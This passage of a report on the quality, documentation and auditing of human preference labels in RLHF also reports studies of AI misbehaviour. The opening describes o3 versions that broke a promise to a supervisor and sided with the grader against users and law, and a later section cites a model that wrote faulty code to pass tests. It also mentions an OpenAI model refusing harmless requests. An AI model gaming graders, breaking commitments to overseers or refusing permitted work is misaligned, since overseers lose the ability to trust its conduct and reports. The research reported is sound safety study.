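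They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but could then finish the job only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
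| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a task about falsifying reports showed a similar change. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Results on individual evaluations were mixed, and the increase was weak or uncertain on two of the four main ones. These versions came from a capabilities run with no safety training, so they were not the o3 that OpenAI released.

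Suppose a model declines all 299 test requests from X, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent or more on similar requests. The model may have learned the policy, or it may have learned to do what a grader seems to want, and the test results would look the same. To check, a developer could fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards refusals in X, and another on documents in which it does not. If the second copy starts naming sellers, the original result holds only while the model expects a grader to reward refusal.

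### What label evidence still adds

Behavioural tests should be the main evidence for a claim about the trained model, but they cover a limited number of prompts and don't explain failures. Evidence about the labels helps with both problems.

Checking the preference data can rule out known causes of failure. For example, a developer can show that the file contains enough pairs from X, that pharmacists have inspected a sample, and that some pairs for permitted questions mark a needless refusal as the worse answer. The last check guards against the kind of imbalance that once led an OpenAI model to refuse harmless requests.

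Labels also help to trace a fault. Suppose the finished model names a seller in 4 per cent of requests that are presented as fiction. The developer can look up the fictional requests in the preference file:

1. If there are none, the data has a gap.
2. If the labels favour naming a seller, the guideline or the annotators are at fault.
3. If the labels are right but the reward model scores them the wrong way round, the reward model needs correcting.
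4. If the reward model scores them correctly, the cause probably lies in the policy update or in another reward.

Without the labels and their guideline versions, the developer could only guess which step to repair.

Finally, a good record makes corrections repeatable and may make their effects predictable. Reward models often give high scores to headings, lists and long answers. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a set of reward models on the same 5,997 pairs, changing only the labels to make some features more or less valuable. They checked which features tended to appear in the answers whose scores had changed most, and used this to forecast how the language model would respond before any reinforcement learning took place.

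They set aside two of the eight altered reward models because many answers ran to the length limit. For the other six, they correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which their forecasts were consistent and explained 82 per cent of the size of the response after 200 training steps.

Forecasts of which corrections would best close the gap between the reward and true quality were accurate for only about 30 steps. By step 200, the ranking of these experimental corrections had reversed, though three more realistic upgrades kept their order. The experiment used a language model with only 1.7 billion parameters and approximated true quality with stronger reward models. Even so, it is unusually direct evidence that a documented change in labels can have a predictable effect on behaviour.

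### When a program gives the reward

Human labels are now one of several sources of reward that shape a trained model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's work, for instance by running unit tests on its code. OpenAI describes a mix of reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. Højmark and colleagues report that leading labs are massively scaling up reinforcement learning and train their models extensively on coding. They don't give the share of training that is based on human labels, but that share falls if automatically checked training grows faster than training on preferences. If each starts at 100 units of computing and only the checked part grows, to 900, the share drops from 50 to 10 per cent even if the labels stay the same.

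The share of computing is only a rough guide to influence. No unit test can decide whether a refusal to name a drug seller was appropriate, so behaviour in X still depends on human labels or on a model that applies rules written by people. People also create the automatic checks, which can be just as flawed as labels. Wen and colleagues used an automatic check as the reward for programming, and the model learned to write faulty programs that passed simple tests. Unit tests, reference answers and grading instructions therefore need versions, acceptance criteria and independent review, as labelling guidelines do.

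Training on checked rewards can also change behaviour it was not meant to affect. A model that learns to finish coding tasks by any means may become more willing to help with a request in X. The labels for X would still be sound, but the developer would have to repeat the behavioural tests after every later stage of training, including stages that use no human labels.

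## What can someone outside the developer check?

A regulator, customer or researcher can check only what the developer publishes or agrees to show, while the developer's own engineers can trace a bad answer back to the labels and the guideline. Several formats exist for publishing information about annotation, but the companies behind the most capable models publish almost none of it.

### Formats for describing a dataset

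The best-known format is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. The creators of a dataset answer a fixed list of questions about it. *dopanim* (2024), a set of animal photographs labelled by several people, comes with a datasheet in the usual seven parts: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Three questions in the preprocessing part cover cleaning and labelling together, and creators can answer all three without giving an error rate.

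A datasheet describes a finished dataset. Hutchinson and colleagues, in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020), borrow from software engineering and propose one document for each stage of making the data:

1. The requirements specification sets out what the data is for and what it must contain.
2. The design document explains how the team will meet those requirements, for instance why it will recruit pharmacists.
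3. The implementation diary records decisions and surprises during collection.
4. The testing report compares the result with the requirements.
5. The maintenance plan covers who will correct errors and how.

This is the closest of the formats to functional safety, because a dataset can fail its testing report.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) focuses on the annotators. Dataset creators answer questions about how they formulated the task, chose annotators, picked a platform, set the pay, analysed the labels, and plan to release and maintain the data. They also explain how annotators could contact them and how they turned individual answers into final labels.

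People have to read all these documents, but software can read the Croissant format. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes Croissant's responsible-AI extension. The extension has separate fields for the annotation protocol, the platform, the number of labels per item, the annotators' demographics, any machine annotation tools, and the way raw labels became final ones. A program could search thousands of datasets for those with only one label per item, but it couldn't verify that the entries are true.

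*On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) found that about 41 per cent of the papers describing annotated scientific datasets mentioned no method of validating the labels. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) proposes a form for rating dataset documentation. The rater classifies who did the labelling, such as several experts or an AI model, and notes where the paper supports that classification, so others can check the rating.

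### A sample record

A record for an invented dataset of 6,000 pairs of answers about medicines could look like this:

| Field | Entry | What a checker could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Train a reward model to prefer medically sound answers | The requirement behind it |
| Acceptance criterion | At most 2 wrong final labels in 124 random pairs | A copy dated before labelling began |
| Guideline | Version 3.1 for every label | The text and its change history |
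| Annotators | 45 pharmacists in Ireland and India, hired through a supplier and its subcontractor | Licences and test results |
| Pay | $40 an hour, no time limit per pair | Pay records and time logs |
| Labels | 3 per pair, 18,000 in all, no AI suggestions | Every label, with the annotator's code and the time |
| Agreement | 81% between pairs of annotators; Fleiss' kappa 0.62 | The same file, to recompute both figures |
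| Exclusions | None | The log of rejected batches |
| Inspection | 1 wrong final label in 124 | The inspector's decisions |
| Questions from annotators | 31 | The questions and the team's replies |

No single format covers the whole table. The criterion and inspection belong in Hutchinson's requirements specification and testing report. Pay and contact with annotators come from *CrowdWorkSheets*, and the number of labels per item is a Croissant field. The agreement figure resembles a question in *Healthsheet* (2022), a version of the datasheet for medical data.

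Staying within the limit of 2 errors in 124 pairs rules out an error rate of 5 per cent or more at 95 per cent confidence. A reader can check that calculation from the summary alone, but needs the third column to find out whether the inspection took place.

### What developers publish now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. The 2025 edition replaced 55 of the indicators and made others stricter, so the drop doesn't measure secrecy alone. But companies also cooperated less. Of those contacted, 30 per cent agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 per cent a year earlier, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs the project.

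Twelve indicators cover how companies acquire data, and three of these concern people who create or label data for the model. A company meets those three by disclosing the main sources of this data, the instructions given to the workers, and the workers' pay, location and protections. IBM met all twelve, AI21 Labs eleven, Google and Meta four each, Anthropic three, OpenAI one, and Mistral and xAI none. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* marks all three indicators on human data "Not disclosed".

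A checker would learn little about label quality even from a full score, because none of the 100 indicators covers annotator agreement, qualification tests or error rates. A company also earns the point for working conditions if it discloses that it doesn't know what they are, which is useful to know but doesn't help anyone check the labels.

System cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, are hardly more informative. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 has one paragraph on crowd workers, who are hired through outside platforms and help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The paragraph doesn't cover how many there are, what they earn, what instructions they follow or how anyone checks their labels. The contents page of Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists a section with the same title. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*,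 Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the training section of the November card and those of earlier cards.

The public summaries of training content that EU law requires don't give outsiders enough information to check annotation work. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5 mentions "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" as one type of content, but gives no information about annotators. The form for these summaries has headings for crawled, licensed, user and synthetic data, but not for labels that a developer commissions from people.

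*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that these summaries should help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. They often do this badly. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave most of them a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. In California, OpenAI and Anthropic also kept their first filings general, PYMNTS reports in *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

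A developer can release a model's weights without releasing its labels. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

Some research datasets, such as PRISM, include every individual label. This let Ghafouri and colleagues find PRISM's inconsistent scores without its creators' cooperation, and readers can check their analysis against the same file. Nobody outside Anthropic can do this with the published information on Opus 5.

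### Four levels of access

An outsider can have much more access than a published summary gives:

| Access | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Published summary | Missing answers, contradictory figures, changes between versions | False statements that fit together |
| Records shown to an auditor | Wrong calculations, missing reviews, implausibly fast work | Well-made forgeries, mistakes that most annotators share |
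| Re-labelling of a random sample | Careless or invented labels, rules missing from the guideline | A bad guideline, mistakes that both teams make |
| Proof of training data | A file that someone changed or replaced after the audit | Whether the labels are right, or who made them |

An auditor's chance of finding faults depends on who selects the records. Suppose 20 of 100 batches have serious faults. An auditor who draws ten at random has about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one faulty batch, but if the developer chooses the ten, the chance may be zero. Auditors also need to see the rejected batches.

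Few companies report giving outsiders such access. Judging by the scores Wan and colleagues published, at most two of the 13 companies, IBM and Writer, named an outside party with direct access to their training data.

### Re-labelling a random sample

Re-labelling gives evidence about the labels without relying on the developer's records. An auditor draws a sample, and a new team labels it from the same guideline without seeing the original labels. An expert then examines the differences.

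How the sample is drawn determines what relabelling can detect. Suppose careful annotators agree with each other on 81 per cent of pairs, but five of the original 45 annotators clicked at random. The new team would then match about 78 per cent of the original labels. With 400 labels drawn from the whole file, the margin of error is 4 percentage points either way, so the auditor could easily miss the 3-point drop.

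Random clicking would be much easier to find with 40 labels from each annotator. The new team would match about 32 of the 40 labels from a careful annotator and about 20 from someone who clicked at random. This check requires 1,800 labels and a file that links each one to an annotator's code.

The auditor should also measure how often members of the new team agree with each other, as in the two-team test of a guideline. If they agree with each other much more often than with the original labels, the two teams probably applied different rules or hold different values.

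### Proving that the audited file was used

A developer could have one dataset audited and train on another. The simplest safeguard is a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single label changes the hash. Klie and colleagues published hashes of the three data files behind their survey, so anyone can confirm that they have the same files. They used MD5, an old method that is adequate for finding accidental changes. But attackers can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a developer with a reason to cheat should have to use a stronger method, such as SHA-256.

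*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) extends this to a whole training run. The developer hashes the data and settings, then repeatedly combines the hashes two at a time until one "root" hash remains, and signs it. If each of 6,000 preference pairs has its own hash, 13 further hashes are enough to prove that a particular pair was in the signed file without revealing the other pairs.

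The signature proves which data and settings the developer committed to, but not that training used them. To check this, the verifier repeats the training with the signed data and settings and compares the resulting model with the developer's. This assumes that identical inputs always produce an identical model, but in practice large runs on many chips often differ slightly because of rounding.

Proof-of-learning methods allow for such differences. As *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains, the developer keeps snapshots of the model and a list of the data used between them. The verifier reruns the training between some of the snapshots and rejects the proof if the results differ too much from the developer's. Rerunning all of it would take as much computation as the original training, and any tolerance for differences could let a forged record pass.

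*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds two checks. The developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, so nobody can pick a convenient one afterwards. A model also temporarily fits data unusually well just after training on it, which helps the verifier check whether a particular item was in the training data. These methods caught all the attacks known from earlier work on proof of learning. Ruling out a few hundred hidden pairs among millions of items would be harder, and a few hundred could be enough to change how a model handles one topic.

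With RLHF, the proof has to cover two training runs, one for the reward model and one for the policy. To check the first, an auditor could watch the developer retrain the reward model from the audited preference file, which takes far less compute than repeating all of post-training. The auditor would then compare the original and retrained models' scores on the same set of answers. A signed record of the policy update would also have to contain the original reward model's hash, because otherwise the developer could have used a different reward model.

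None of this is standard practice. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers tended to make general and unverifiable claims about their data, especially for fine-tuning and reward modelling. Publishing a hash of the preference file would take almost no effort, but Anthropic's 2026 summary doesn't include one.

### Reasons for secrecy

Annotators have a right to privacy. The template in *Data Cards* (2022) has fields for their expertise, language, location and gender, and in a pool of 45 people, a combination of these can identify someone. One solution is to break the link between people and labels. In a sample answer in *CrowdWorkSheets*, a dataset's creators explain that they can't connect responses to individuals, so annotators can't withdraw theirs later. This also prevents anyone from drawing 40 labels from each annotator. Replacing names with codes is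 a better compromise if a separate party holds the list of names.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets, which is reasonable because a competitor could copy the expertise in a detailed guideline. This concern is a better argument for confidential audits than for no audit. Wan and colleagues also suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about training data, but that reason is weaker for labels that a developer commissioned itself. IBM's full score shows that disclosure is possible, although a company that sells mainly to businesses may gain more from disclosing than the maker of a consumer chatbot.

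Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that disclosure is increasingly private and argues that this can't replace public transparency. Developers could combine the two for annotation records by letting an auditor examine everything in confidence and publish the tests, sample sizes, results and hash of the file. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, so the audit report should disclose who chose and paid them.

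Subcontracting makes it hard for even the developer to know how the annotation was done. A developer may send instructions to a supplier, which rewrites them for a second company that recruits the annotators. Stanford CRFM's indicator on instructions only requires developers to disclose what they gave the supplier. If the second company added "prefer the friendlier answer", the published version wouldn't include it. An auditor should ask for the text that annotators saw on their screens. The developer can secure access to it by writing contracts that require each supplier to keep records, allow audits and pass on the same duties to its subcontractors. The records and audits would also make it easier to find the fake experts and spam reported at some suppliers.

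Publishing a safety guideline in full could help people evade a model's safeguards. A guideline on requests for prescription drugs needs examples that show annotators which requests are acceptable, and a buyer could use them to phrase a request that the model will answer. Developers can publish the general rules and some harmless examples, and show the rest only to auditors. If they also publish a hash of the full guideline, they can't secretly change it later. Information about pay, qualification tests and agreement figures doesn't help anyone evade safeguards, so this risk doesn't justify withholding it.

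### Working conditions as evidence about labels

Knowing annotators' working conditions can also help a checker judge the labels. If annotators earn $0.60 per comparison, someone who takes three minutes to check the medical claims earns $12 an hour, while someone who skims both answers in one minute earns $36. The template in *Data Cards* has a field for the average cost per task, but a checker also needs the time per task to see the incentive to skim.

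Annotators are often the first to notice that a guideline is wrong, so they need a way to report it. They may stay silent if they aren't paid for the time it takes to report a problem, if they fear losing the job, or if they can only contact a subcontractor that didn't write the rules. Anthropic requires platforms to follow its wellness standards for crowd workers, but the details are in its procurement contracts, so an outsider can't check whether the standards include paid time for reporting problems.

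An auditor can test whether reporting works by adding a few pairs that the guideline plainly doesn't cover. If all 45 annotators label them and nobody asks a question, the low number of complaints on file isn't evidence that the guideline is clear.
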